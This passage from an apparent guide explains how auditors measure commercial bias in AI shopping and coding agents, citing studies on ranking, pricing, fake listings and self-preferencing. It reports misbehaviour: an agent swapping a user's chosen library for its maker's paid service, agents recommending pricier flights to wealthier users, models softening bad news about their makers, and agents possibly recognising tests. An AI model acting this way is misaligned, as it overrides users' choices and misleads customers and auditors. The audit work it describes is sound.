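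| The delivery date and return terms | A cheap offer may be slow to arrive or hard to return |

Screenshots alone can miss useful information. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also saved the data that the websites sent to the browser, which included details of ChatGPT's product displays that weren't on the screen. Even a complete record of what the customer could see leaves out some of what the agent considered. Through the API, ChatGPT's search returned about 37 pages per question, but the answer cited only about three. Saving the results of an ordinary search at the same moment gives the auditor at least some alternatives to compare with the purchase.

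The amount charged matters because agents can misquote prices. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* cites a Product.ai study in which chatbots gave the correct current price in 85% of the 913 answers the company could check. The auditor should also include delivery, tax and discounts. A $9.99 pack with $4.99 delivery costs more than a $12.49 pack with free delivery, so an auditor who compared only the listed prices would be wrong about which is cheaper. The auditor can decide how much weight to give quality and speed later, when scoring the purchase.

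Real purchases can also test companies' promises. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), Google said in January that it prohibits merchants from showing a higher price in AI Mode than on their own websites. An auditor could check this by taking the same product to checkout in AI Mode and on the merchant's website at the same time. Which? reports that Britain's competition regulator has confirmed that consumer information rules cover retailers' AI agents, so an auditor there could also check what an agent tells customers before they pay.

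Most runs can stop at the cart, which saves money and avoids unnecessary deliveries. The auditor might complete the purchase in 40 of 400 runs to check that nothing changes at checkout. If all 40 match their carts, the true rate of mismatches could still be as high as about 7%. Some agents don't reach checkout. Scott (2026) reported in *ChatGPT shopping experience overhauled after Instant Checkout failure* that OpenAI had retreated from Instant Checkout, so a test of ChatGPT may end with a link to a shop unless the customer has the newer ChatGPT Wallet.

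The auditor should return a few of the purchases and record who pays the postage, how long the refund takes and whether the agent helps. Returning everything would cost the sellers money and might lead a shop to restrict the account, so it is better to use or donate the rest.

### Access and the treatment of testers

An agent that can't open a shop's website will never buy there, whatever its commercial ties, so a technical failure can look like a preference. Retail Week's *ChatGPT shopping agent falters on half of UK’s big four grocers* reported in 2025 that shoppers using ChatGPT's agent could have technical problems at two of Britain's four largest supermarkets. The auditor should count these failures separately and, where possible, repeat the comparison using only shops that the agent can reach.

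Terms of service can also limit the test. Many shops and assistants restrict automated data collection or accounts under invented names, so the auditor needs legal advice or permission before starting. Volunteers who shop by hand from their own accounts avoid some of these problems, but they are slower and harder to match. European researchers may get another way to study ChatGPT. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which subjects it to independent audits and to rules on researchers' access to data.

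An operator that recognises a tester could also give them better service. New accounts, automated browsers and hundreds of similar requests are possible clues, and the model might treat an oddly precise request as a test. Shops may also be able to tell agents from people. According to Digiday, the security company HUMAN says it can identify requests from Meta's agent Muse, and that Muse is 25% more likely than other agents to reach checkout. A shop with such a tool could show Muse different offers from those it shows people, and an auditor might wrongly blame the agent for the result.

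Realistic requests reduce the risk that the agent or its operator will notice the test. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used questions from real conversations, with a median length of eight words and the original spelling. They also connected through home internet addresses in the Netherlands. But they used fresh, logged-out sessions, so their results may not apply to customers whose past purchases and conversations the assistant remembers.

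The best check is to have a group of ordinary customers make some of the same requests from their own accounts. If the agent favours the owned seller in 60% of the customers' purchases but only 40% of the test purchases, the auditor should find out why before publishing the lower figure. Differences in the customers' histories could explain the gap, so the auditor would first compare them with test accounts that have similar histories. If the two groups' results agree, special treatment is less likely but still possible, because the operator may have recognised the customers too.

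## Judging choices against price and quality

After a test purchase, the auditor knows what the agent bought and some of what it passed over, but not what the customer wanted, because the request left that out. The auditor therefore has to assume something about the customer before saying that the customer got a worse deal. Sometimes it is enough to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. Otherwise the auditor has to judge which offers are close substitutes, or how much money a better rating is worth.

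Suppose an agent told to "buy AA batteries" finds four packs of 20 disposable alkaline batteries and buys pack A. The figures are invented, and the prices include delivery.

| Pack | Price | Rating | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 | 4.5 | 2 days |
| B | $10 | 4.5 | 2 days |
| C | $8 | 4.3 | 2 days |
| D | $7 | 4.6 | 6 days |

### Dominated options

A *dominated option* is worse than an available alternative in at least one respect the user cares about and better in none. Pack B dominates pack A because it costs $2 less and has the same rating and delivery time. The auditor can establish this without knowing how the user weighs price against quality. Without B, the case against A would be weaker, because a user could reasonably prefer A to C, which has a lower rating, or to D, which takes four days longer to arrive.

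The verdict that a product is dominated depends on having listed everything the user might care about. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, shows part of a product list given to shopping agents. A Colgate toothpaste costs $12.96 and has 4.7 stars from 47,933 reviews, while a Boka toothpaste costs $35.97 and has 4.5 stars from 44,311 reviews. The Colgate is better on all three measures, but the Boka is fluoride-free, so it isn't dominated for someone who avoids fluoride.

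The list comes from ACES, a mock online shop that Allouah and colleagues built to test agents. The earlier finding on "Sponsored" labels comes from the same work. In the simplest tests, eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating, so the other seven were dominated. An agent choosing at random would miss the best listing 87.5% of the time. When that listing was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in 63.7% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 9.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. When it was instead rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of runs. Some agents noticed the better listing but rejected it, for instance because they attributed the lower price to a display error.

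Nobody had paid for any of these listings, so a dominated choice isn't by itself a sign of commercial bias. Auditors seldom find such a clear comparison in real shops, except when several sellers offer the same product. The more expensive flight in the experiment by Wu and colleagues allowed a comparison almost as clear, which makes those results easier to interpret.

### Extra cost over the best comparable offer

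When no offer dominates the agent's choice, the auditor can decide which offers are close enough to compare and calculate:

extra cost = price paid − lowest price among comparable offers

If a comparable pack needs at least 4.4 stars and delivery within three days, the agent should have bought B, which costs $2 less than A. If 4.3 stars is enough, it should have bought C, which costs $4 less. If delivery time doesn't matter either, it should have bought D, which costs $5 less. All three rules are defensible for batteries, so the auditor should choose one before seeing what the agent bought and also report the results under the others, because a finding that disappears when the minimum rating moves from 4.4 to 4.3 is weak.

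An audit should compare packs of different sizes by price per battery, but only within a limited range of sizes. Someone with one remote control gains little from a pack of 100, even if each battery costs less.

Extra cost can't be negative, because the chosen pack is one of the comparable offers. An unbiased agent that sometimes makes mistakes will therefore have a positive average extra cost. Suppose the average is $1.10 when a seller pays a commission and $0.70 when it doesn't. Only the 40-cent difference is evidence of bias, and an auditor who reported the full $1.10 would be attributing ordinary errors to the commission.

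### Estimating weights from many choices

Extra cost does not measure what the money bought above the minimum standard. The auditor can study how an agent trades price against quality by estimating the weight the agent gives to each feature. The usual tool is the *conditional logit model*, which the economist Daniel McFadden described in 1974.

The model gives each offer a score, U = V + ε. V is a weighted sum of the offer's features, and ε is a random part that allows for different choices on different runs. The agent picks the offer with the highest U. Under the model's standard assumption about how ε varies, the chance of picking offer j out of J offers is:

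P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V_J)]

Two offers with the same V each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one offer's V is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, since exp(1) is about 2.72 and 2.72/(2.72 + 1) is 0.73. Adding b to an offer's V multiplies its odds by exp(b).

The auditor doesn't know the weights in advance. A computer finds the values that make the recorded choices most likely, which works well only if the features vary independently of one another. In a real shop they seldom do, since popular products tend to be near the top of the page. ACES avoids this by shuffling the products in every run and randomly changing their prices, ratings and review counts. It also assigns three labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick", which is an endorsement by the shop, and a warning that few items remain. The score for each product is then:

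V = p + t + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(reviews) + θ

Here p is the weight of the product's position, t is the weight of any label, and a, b and c are the weights of price, rating and number of reviews. Because the formula uses the logarithm of price, a 10% price rise has the same effect on a stapler as on a washing machine. θ is a constant for each product that covers everything else about it, such as its brand.

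The shop had eight categories of eight products each. Its default prompt said that the customer hadn't specified any requirements and told the agent to use its best judgement. The estimated weights therefore describe the agents' defaults when instructions are incomplete.

### How much first place is worth

The researchers showed the shop to agents either as a screenshot or as a text list. For Claude Sonnet 4 reading the text list, the weight of first place was 2.010 and the weight of the logarithm of price was −2.575. Each position's weight is relative to the eighth and last place. If λ is the ratio of the two prices, first place exactly offsets a higher price when:

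2.010 − 2.575 ln λ = 0

λ = exp(2.010/2.575) ≈ 2.2

So the model would be as likely to choose a pack of batteries at about $22 in first place as an otherwise identical pack at $10 in last place. The price difference that first place offsets depends heavily on which position it is compared with. Second place has a weight of 1.370, so moving from second to first offsets a price only about 28% higher. The factor of 2.2 also goes beyond most of the data, because about 95% of the random price changes kept a product between 0.56 and 1.8 times its original price.

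The labels also had large effects. The table shows how often an agent reading text would choose a product after one change, starting from a 10% share.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 22.7% | 25.7% | 16.4% |

All three models were less likely to choose products with the advertising label and much more likely to choose products the shop endorsed, although neither label contained any information about quality in this test. A company that runs both the shop and the agent could therefore steer the agent toward its own products by endorsing them, even if the agent's instructions were neutral. The agent's tendency to avoid advertised products would do little to prevent this.

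These figures are from 2025. Besbes and colleagues have since presented results with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They still report that sponsored labels reduce a product's chances of being selected, endorsements raise them, and the effect of position differs between models.

The exact weights change between model versions, though. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the most-chosen toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and the Fitbit Versa's share of fitness-watch choices fell by 25 percentage points, although the products were the same. The preview version was slightly less likely to choose products from the top row of the page, while the final version was more likely to. An auditor therefore has to estimate the weights again for each model version.

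### From the agent's weights to the user's loss

The weights describe how an agent chooses, which may differ from what its user values. Weights on a product's place in a list are plainly faults, since the customer gains nothing from that placement. The trade-off between price and rating is harder to judge. Claude Sonnet 4 treated an extra 0.1 stars as worth a price about 46% higher, so it would be equally likely to choose a 4.5-star pack at $10 and a 4.6-star pack at $14.60.

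The best way to judge the trade-off between price and rating is to run the same choice experiment with people and compare the weight they give each factor with the weight the agent gives it. Without such data, the auditor can report the break-even value, which here is $4.60 for an extra 0.1 stars. Anyone who values the higher rating at less than that would be worse off with the more expensive pack, and readers can judge how many customers this describes.

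A short statement about the customer can change the weights considerably. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to ignore position and added that the user was price sensitive, the price weight went from −2.575 to −6.206, and moving a product from last place to first offset a price increase of only about 20%. The instruction to ignore position did little by itself, since the same move still offset a price 2.1 times as high.

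The constant θ doesn't measure quality either. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the title of one mousepad for the seller, shopping agents running on GPT-4.1 chose it 21.8 percentage points more often, although the mousepad was the same. Most such rewrites had no significant effect.

The model also assumes that the relative odds of two offers don't depend on what else is on the list. If a seller lists the same batteries twice, the model predicts that the duplicate will take sales from every pack in proportion to that pack's sales. In practice the duplicate will probably take most of its sales from the original listing, so the auditor should merge duplicates before estimating anything.

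An auditor who only needs the weights on price and quality can cancel the effect of position instead of measuring it. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* applies the same method to hotel choices by 29 models. It shows each model every set of hotels twice, with the options swapped the second time, so a simple preference for one position cancels out.

### A deal that was too good

All of these benchmarks rely on the listings being true. In November 2026, Search Engine Journal published a test in which nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped for six Christmas presents, with ten made-up listings for each. One listing in each set was an obvious fake, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price about a fifth to a quarter of the others. The fake scented candle cost $6, while the others cost $24 to $40. The models bought the fake in 1,202 of 3,239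 purchases, or 37%.

An auditor who compared only price and rating would rank the models almost backwards, because the fake dominates every other listing on those two measures. Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 trips, so it would seem to have chosen a dominated option every time. Claude Haiku bought it 216 times and would have the best record. The extra-cost measure would count an agent that bought a genuine candle for $24 as having overpaid by $18.

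A conditional logit model has the same weakness, because a lower price always raises a listing's odds of being chosen, even when the price is low enough to be a warning sign. With the price weight for Claude Sonnet 4, a listing at a quarter of the price has about 35 times the odds of an otherwise identical one.

The auditor should set aside suspiciously cheap offers until someone has checked the seller or placed an order. A workable rule might cover any offer below half the median price, though this would mean checking genuine clearance sales too. The rule has to apply to every seller, because removing cheap offers only from unaffiliated sellers would hide losses caused by favouring the affiliated one.

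No seller was paying for these choices, but the errors followed patterns that an auditor could mistake for commercial bias. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first in the list and 34% of the time when it came elsewhere. They bought it 53% of the time when asked for the best value and 19% of the time when the request stated no preference. The vaguest request was therefore the safest, whereas Wadi and Ma found the reverse with coffee. In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it still bought the fake. The tests used the models directly, so consumer apps with their own checks might do better.

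On shelves without the fake, the models chose a 4.9-star listing in 78% of purchases and one with a genuinely lower price in 16%. The listings were otherwise nearly identical, so an auditor measuring extra cost would count most of that 78% as overspending unless they treated the rating difference as important. The buyers were worse off only if the higher rating was worth less to them than the extra cost.

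### Dearer flights for richer users

An agent can also steer people towards higher prices when no seller benefits. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, reports 325,000 experiments on 13 models. The models recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes from fixed catalogues of 200 options each. The 32 invented users made the same requests, but in most conditions the agent could look up personal details such as their finances. The researchers compared the average price of the agent's five recommendations between wealthier and poorer users.

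With full access to the users' profiles, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average for the wealthier users. The gap was $92 for GPT-5.5 and $13 for GPT-5-nano. When the researchers blocked only the financial details, no model's gap exceeded $17, which is good evidence that the models were responding to wealth.

Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that those averages don't establish harm, because a wealthier traveller may prefer a more comfortable seat. The averages also include requests for the most comfortable flight. But some users asked for the cheapest flight, which gives the auditor a benchmark. For that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthier users and $128 to poorer ones. Both groups had the same catalogue, so the flights recommended to wealthier users could have been at least $208 cheaper on average. The gap was only about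 $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a price limit in dollars nearly removed the gap for most of the capable models.

The $208 is the difference between the two groups, although the paper's discussion describes it as the amount above the cheapest option. The cheapest flight in the catalogue cost $91, but the researchers averaged the prices of five recommendations, so even a perfect list could average more than $91. Subtracting $91 from $336 would therefore probably overstate the avoidable cost.

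Even the clear failure by Gemini 2.5 Flash isn't evidence of commercial bias, because the experiment had no paying seller. A company that took a percentage of each sale would still profit from the same tendency. At a rate like Shopify's 0.3%, a fare $198 higher would earn it another 59 cents. An auditor would have to run the test with and without the commission to find out whether it caused any of the increase.

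The users were fictional, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. OpenAI said the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*.

### From a higher price to a finding of bias

The argument from "the choice cost more" to "the choice was biased" needs four claims:

1. The agent chose an offer that cost more than a genuine, comparable one.
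2. The customer could have bought the cheaper offer at that moment.
3. The extra money didn't buy anything that was worth as much to the customer.
4. The agent would have chosen differently without the commercial tie.

Claims 1 to 3 establish that the customer got a worse deal, and claim 4 connects that deal to the company's interest. The comparison with the $6 candle fails at claim 1 because the cheap offer wasn't genuine. Claims 1 to 3 are well supported for the wealthier traveller who asked for the cheapest flight, but the study included no tie that could test claim 4. An agent that always picks the paying seller when two packs are equally good satisfies only claim 4, so it is biased even though the customer loses nothing.

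Claim 2 concerns what the customer could buy, even if the search system hid the offer from the model.

For claim 4, the auditor can assign the tie to sellers at random and add it to the conditional logit model as another feature. For example, with invented weights of 0.5 for the tie and −2.5 for the logarithm of price, the agent accepts a price about 22% higher from the seller with the tie, since exp(0.5/2.5) is 1.22. Because a price weight near zero inflates such premiums, the auditor should also report how many choices the tie changed.

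### Quality the auditor can't see

An operator can object to claim 3 by arguing that the more expensive offer was better in ways the audit missed. The seller may deliver on time more often, accept returns more readily or sell fewer faulty products. This objection will sometimes be right, and adding more reviews and ratings to the model won't rule it out.

This objection has much less force when the auditor controls the tie. If a coin toss decides which seller pays the commission, sellers with and without the tie will be equally reliable on average. Better delivery then can't explain why the agent chooses a seller more often when that seller pays. This supports claim 4, but the auditor still needs to know about delivery to work out how much the customer lost.

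With a deployed agent, the auditor can compare choices before and after a commercial tie changes. A new commission doesn't make a seller's batteries more reliable. If the agent suddenly starts choosing that seller when the commission begins, while prices, stock and delivery terms stay the same, hidden quality is an unlikely explanation. Stores often launch a campaign alongside a discount or new stock, so the auditor has to record those changes too. An agent that earns no commission from the store can serve as a comparison, because a real improvement in the offer should also attract its purchases.

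Comparing the same sealed pack from two sellers also narrows the objection, since only the sellers' service can differ. Test purchases can measure much of that service, including late parcels and the cost of a return. Suppose the agent pays $2 more to use a seller that delivers 98% of orders on time instead of 93%. The risk of a late parcel falls by 5 percentage points, so the customer pays $40 for each late parcel avoided. That might be worth it for a birthday present, but few people would pay it for spare batteries.

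The auditor should also ask whether the agent could have known about the hidden quality. If neither the model nor the ranking had any data on late deliveries, the agent may have relied on ownership as a sign of reliability. Under Haupt's definition, this is acceptable only if the estimate is correct on average. The operator often has the delivery and return records that would show whether it is. If the operator doesn't release them, the auditor can report the extra cost and how much better the hidden quality would have to be to justify it.

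## Separating owned sellers from unaffiliated ones

A retailer's agent may choose the retailer's own batteries because they are reliable or because the retailer earns more from them. To test whether ownership itself affects the choice, an auditor can compare owned products with similar unaffiliated ones, show the agent the same product under a different owner, or give the same request to rival companies' agents. Each comparison requires the auditor to know which sellers have ties to the retailer.

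### Mapping the ties

| Tie | Example | Why an auditor might misjudge it |
|---|---|---|
| Own brand | Amazon's Solimo | The name may not mention the owner |
| Own retail arm | A Duracell pack sold by Amazon itself | Other merchants may sell the same pack on the same page |
| Own delivery service | A merchant that pays Amazon to store and ship its stock | The merchant looks independent |
| Shareholding | Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic | The gain may go to the investor, not the developer |
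| Cloud partner | A cloud company that supplies the developer's computing power | The terms are often secret |
| Paid placement | Shopify's promoted placements | Rates can change within months |

Own brands can be hard to recognise from their names. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) searched listings for 23 of Amazon's brand names. Seventeen of these, including Goodthreads and Mountain Falls, don't contain the word "Amazon".

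Overlooking an ownership tie can hide part of an agent's bias. Suppose an agent chooses among three equally good packs of batteries. It picks the company's main brand 40% of the time, a second brand the company owns 40% of the time, and an independent brand 20% of the time, so each owned brand has a 20-percentage-point lead over the independent one. An auditor who thinks the second brand is independent will compare the main brand's 40% with the other two brands' average of 30%, and report a gap of 10 points, half the true gap.

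Counting too many sellers as owned can make an agent look biased when it isn't. In Jellyfish's comparison, for example, independent merchants may have sold some of the toys from Amazon's store. An auditor who counted every toy from that store as Amazon's own would report almost total favouritism by Alexa for Shopping.

Shareholdings are harder to classify. If Anthropic's Claude recommends cloud services from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, Amazon gains but Anthropic may not. Strictly, this is a commercial tie only if Anthropic also benefits, though a developer has reasons to keep a large investor happy. The auditor should list such cases separately and check whether counting them as ties changes the results.

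### Owned products against similar ones

Amazon has sold its own products alongside other merchants' for years, so its search results are the best-studied example of possible favouritism. Farronato and colleagues recruited 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for about six weeks. The extension collected 228,281 results from 3,019 searches. Amazon's brands made up only 1.3% of the results, but they tended to appear nearer the top.

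The researchers estimated how much nearer with this equation:

rank = α × (Amazon brand) + β × (sponsored) + γX + a constant for each search

X stands for the visible features, including price, reviews, delivery speed and how well the title matches the search. α is the difference in rank between an Amazon brand and another product with the same visible features in the same search. A negative α means the Amazon brand ranks closer to the top.

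Without controlling for the visible features, α was −6.2. Controlling for them, it was −3.8, so Amazon's brands appeared almost four places higher than similar products. Sponsorship was associated with a rise of 6.6 places. Amazon's brands were also 2.8 percentage points more likely to be in the top ten, compared with 9.8 points for sponsored products. The advantage of being an Amazon brand was therefore about 60% as large as the advantage of sponsorship when measured in places, and about 30% as large when measured by the likelihood of being in the top ten.

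Visible features explain more than a third of the original gap, since Amazon's brands tended to be cheaper and have more reviews. Features the researchers couldn't see might explain some of the rest. To check whether shoppers' familiarity with the brand was one of these, the researchers added a marker for 86 major brands, such as Duracell and Pampers. Major brands had no significant advantage, and the result for Amazon's brands barely changed. But the researchers had no data on how often people click on or buy each product, and higher rates for Amazon's brands might justify their higher positions.

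Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, reached a different conclusion for Germany, France and Britain. They measured how visible each product was in unsponsored results across the whole marketplace and found that, after controlling for features such as price and quality, Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible than close competitors from other sellers.

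The two studies differ in country, measure of prominence and controls, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. The European data also came from anonymous searches, while the American data came from real customers whose results Amazon could personalise. A finding about one market or type of account may not apply to another, even within the same company.

### Controlling for features or looking at outcomes

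Both results come from controlling for visible features, which assumes that the auditor has included every feature that could justify a better position. If Amazon Basics batteries last longer than their reviews suggest, the auditor will mistake a deserved advantage for favouritism.

The method also assumes that favouritism hasn't influenced the features, which is doubtful for reviews and sales. A product that has been at the top of the page for a year will have sold more and collected more reviews. If the auditor compares it only with products that have similar sales, the estimate will leave out much of its unfair advantage. Farronato and colleagues controlled for the number of reviews, and Jürgensmeier and Skiera included sales rank among their controls, so both studies may understate past favouritism.

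An *outcome-based test* checks a shop's ranking against what shoppers then buy. If a shop ranks its own batteries higher than they deserve, those batteries should sell worse than others in the same position. For example, if 5% of shoppers buy an independent pack in third place but only 3% buy an owned pack there, the owned pack probably belonged lower. The auditor doesn't have to list everything shoppers care about, because their purchases already reflect it.

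This test assumes that sales reflect what a product is worth to shoppers. An "Overall Pick" label on owned products could raise their sales and hide an unfair ranking. The test can also fail because it compares averages. Suppose 7% of shoppers buy independent packs shown in first place. The shop puts two of its own packs there at different times, and 12% of shoppers buy one while 4% buy the other. Their average is 8%, so the shop passes, although the weaker pack probably didn't belong in first place.

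To measure favouritism in terms of position, the auditor also has to know how much a higher position raises sales. Finding this out usually requires the shop's cooperation. Haupt suggests that platforms measure the effect by ranking products at random for a small share of traffic, such as 0.01%.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) compare the two approaches using simulations and data from companies including Amazon and Expedia. They call a ranking biased if it falls short of the best achievable combination of benefits to buyers and sellers, so a ranking that is simply bad also counts as biased. An auditor looking for commercial bias would still have to show that the losses depend on who owns the sellers.

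The auditor can't use an agent's own purchases as the outcome, so they would need a substitute, such as return rates or the choices of shoppers who can't see who owns each product.

The auditor can also remove the owned products and see what the agent buys instead. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) hid Amazon's brands from human shoppers on Amazon's website, and the shoppers switched to products that were similar in most visible respects. If an agent buys an owned pack for $12, but buys an equally good one for $10 once the owned pack is gone, the auditor has found a dominated choice without deciding in advance which products were comparable.

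### The same product under a different owner

The effect of ownership is easier to isolate when the product stays the same. On Amazon, several merchants may offer the same item on one page, and Amazon selects one of them for the buy box. Differences between products can't explain that choice. *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search* (Lee and Musolff, 2023) examines these selections for 50,486 products between August 2018 and March 2020.

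Lee and Musolff expressed each advantage as the extra price a seller could charge without becoming less likely to be selected. A merchant that used Amazon's delivery service could charge an extra 12.4% of the manufacturer's suggested price, beyond any benefit from faster dispatch. Amazon's own offers had a further advantage of 5.7%. For batteries with a suggested price of $20, this amounts to $2.47 for using Amazon's delivery service and another $1.14 when Amazon is the seller.

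An auditor who compared Amazon only with merchants that use its delivery service would find the $1.14 and miss the $2.47. *Steering in One Click* (Raval, 2022) similarly found that the buy box favours both Amazon's retail arm and its delivery arm. The preference for the delivery arm had much larger effects on the default price and on how often other merchants won the box.

These advantages don't necessarily harm customers. Lee and Musolff estimate that favouring Amazon's offers leaves shoppers slightly better off, by about $9 per product per month in total, because shoppers prefer to buy from Amazon. The estimate assumes that Amazon doesn't raise its prices in response. If it raised them by more than 2%, shoppers could end up worse off.

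Jürgensmeier and Skiera also followed individual products over time, as Amazon changed which merchant was the default seller. In seven of their eight samples, a product was not significantly more visible in search when Amazon was the default seller. The exception was best-selling products in France, which were 4.9% more visible. These results are consistent with the buy box results, since a company could favour itself when choosing a seller but not when ranking products.

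With a copy of the shop or a saved list of products, the auditor can change the listed seller directly. For example, half of the runs could list a pack of batteries as "sold by" the company behind the agent, and the other half could list the same pack as sold by an unaffiliated merchant, with everything else unchanged.

Relabelling has two weaknesses. First, a well-known retailer's name may suggest reliable service, so the agent could be responding to reputation instead of the commercial tie. The auditor can check this by giving the same lists to a model from a rival company that has no commercial reason to favour that retailer. Second, if the operator's search system identifies owned products by a hidden code, changing the visible name won't affect the search ranking, so the test would measure only how the model responds to the name.

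An auditor can also keep the products the same and change which company the model believes developed it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models given a temporary identity then preferred the company associated with it. The effect was large in every condition, but the experiment measured whether models associated a company with positive words, not what they would buy. For a shopping test, the auditor could offer the same batteries from companies A and B, and tell the model in half the runs that A developed it and in the other half that B did.

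### Concentration is not self-preference

When auditors can't change a product's owner, they can compare rival companies' models. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) collected data for such a comparison from coding assistants. Code often relies on outside services, such as file storage or speech recognition, and if a request doesn't name one, the model chooses.

The researchers wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 types of application and gave them to seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek's V2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly useful as history and as an example of the method.

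To measure how unevenly a model spread its choices over providers, Zhang and colleagues used the *Gini index*:

G = [Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ] / (n Σxᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers and xᵢ is how often the model used provider i, with providers ordered from least to most used. If the model uses all providers equally, G is 0. If it uses one of five providers 96 times and the others once each, G is 380/500, or 0.76.

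The median score across models and applications was 0.80, which indicates that a few providers received most of the choices. But the highest possible score rises with the number of providers, from 0.80 with five to 0.95 with twenty, so equal scores for two applications may not mean equal concentration.

A high score also doesn't show who benefits. DeepSeek-V2.5 had one of the highest scores, 0.94 for speech recognition, where it used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers. Google doesn't own DeepSeek, so this preference isn't evidence that DeepSeek favoured its own company. The seven models together used Google's service in more than 78.7% of their speech-recognition answers.

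Market share isn't a reliable benchmark either. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was above 30%, but Microsoft's was 2%. When models replaced a service already in a user's code, Microsoft wasn't the preferred replacement for any of the seven models in the 15 applications for which the researchers compared Google, Amazon and Microsoft. An auditor might have expected OpenAI's models to favour Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by then.

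### When Gemini replaced a free library

The research began when a team member asked for help with a bug in a program that controlled a smart home by voice using Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition library. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a paid service. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

Because the user had already chosen a library, Gemini was overriding a choice instead of making one the user had left open. The replacement also benefited Gemini's maker, but a single case can't show that this was why Gemini made it.

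In the larger test, the models replaced the original provider in 11,582 of 571,057 answers, or about 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, in 3.9% of its answers. Google was the most common replacement, but it accounted for only 14.9% of cases. The models replaced providers more often when users asked them to debug code or translate it into another programming language, tasks that often involve rewriting the code.

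Users could reduce replacements by telling the model which service to keep. This instruction lowered the replacement rate by an average of 19.9 percentage points on a smaller set of prompts, which the researchers chose partly because they often triggered replacements. But users have to know about the problem to guard against it, and 87% of participants in the team's human study didn't directly notice a replacement.

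Comparing Gemini with other models strengthens the evidence that it favoured Google. In the 15 applications that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supported, Gemini preferred Google's service in eight. Most of the other models preferred Amazon more often. But Llama, made by Meta, also preferred Google over Amazon, so a model can have an unusual preference for Google without being owned by Google.

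### Calculating the own-company excess

A simple calculation separates a widely shared preference from one that is stronger in the company's own model:

own-company excess = share in the company's model − average share in rivals' models

Suppose Google's model picks a Google service 70% of the time and rivals' models pick it 60% of the time on average. The own-company excess is 10 percentage points. The other 60 points may reflect a good product or a popular name that all the models learned in training, so they aren't evidence that Google's model favours Google.

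The 10 points aren't conclusive either, because models also differ for reasons unrelated to ownership. If six rivals pick Google 45%, 50%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 75% of the time, their average is 60%, but two of them pick it at least as often as Google's own model does. More runs would make each percentage more precise but wouldn't remove these differences between models. Testing several models from each company would help, since a preference in one Google model might be peculiar to that model.

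A mistake in the map of ties can also distort the baseline. If the rival at 75% belongs to a company in which Google owns a stake, its preference may have a commercial cause too. Without that rival, the average falls to 57% and the excess rises to 13 points. The auditor should report the results with and without that rival.

The auditor should also give every model the same saved list of options, even though this leaves the companies' own search systems out of the test.

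*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) extends this work to newer coding tools. It notes that earlier studies found preferences for particular libraries and cloud companies but left open how far these align with the model maker's own products. To test this, it introduces a benchmark that covers the code models write, the services agents select, and whether the resulting software makes it hard to switch to another supplier.

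*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned experiment on when coding agents write their own code and when they use an existing library. It cites evidence that library preferences can shift when a coding tool moves to a new model version, so an auditor should compare rivals' models released at about the same time.

### How models discuss their makers' controversies

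A model can also favour its company through what it says. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down bad news about their makers. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comments using 25 prompt templates. Some templates asked whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other language models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model wrote it.

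Some models are kinder than others about everyone, and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper allowed for both with this equation:

Y = μ + model + story + judge + template + θχ + ε

Y is the favourability score, μ is the overall average and ε is random variation. The four named terms adjust for differences between models, stories, judges and prompt templates. χ is ½ when the story is about the model's own company and −½ when it isn't, so θ measures how much more favourable the company's models are about their own company after these adjustments. A θ of 1 would mean that the models completely favour their own company and completely disfavour the others.

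| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
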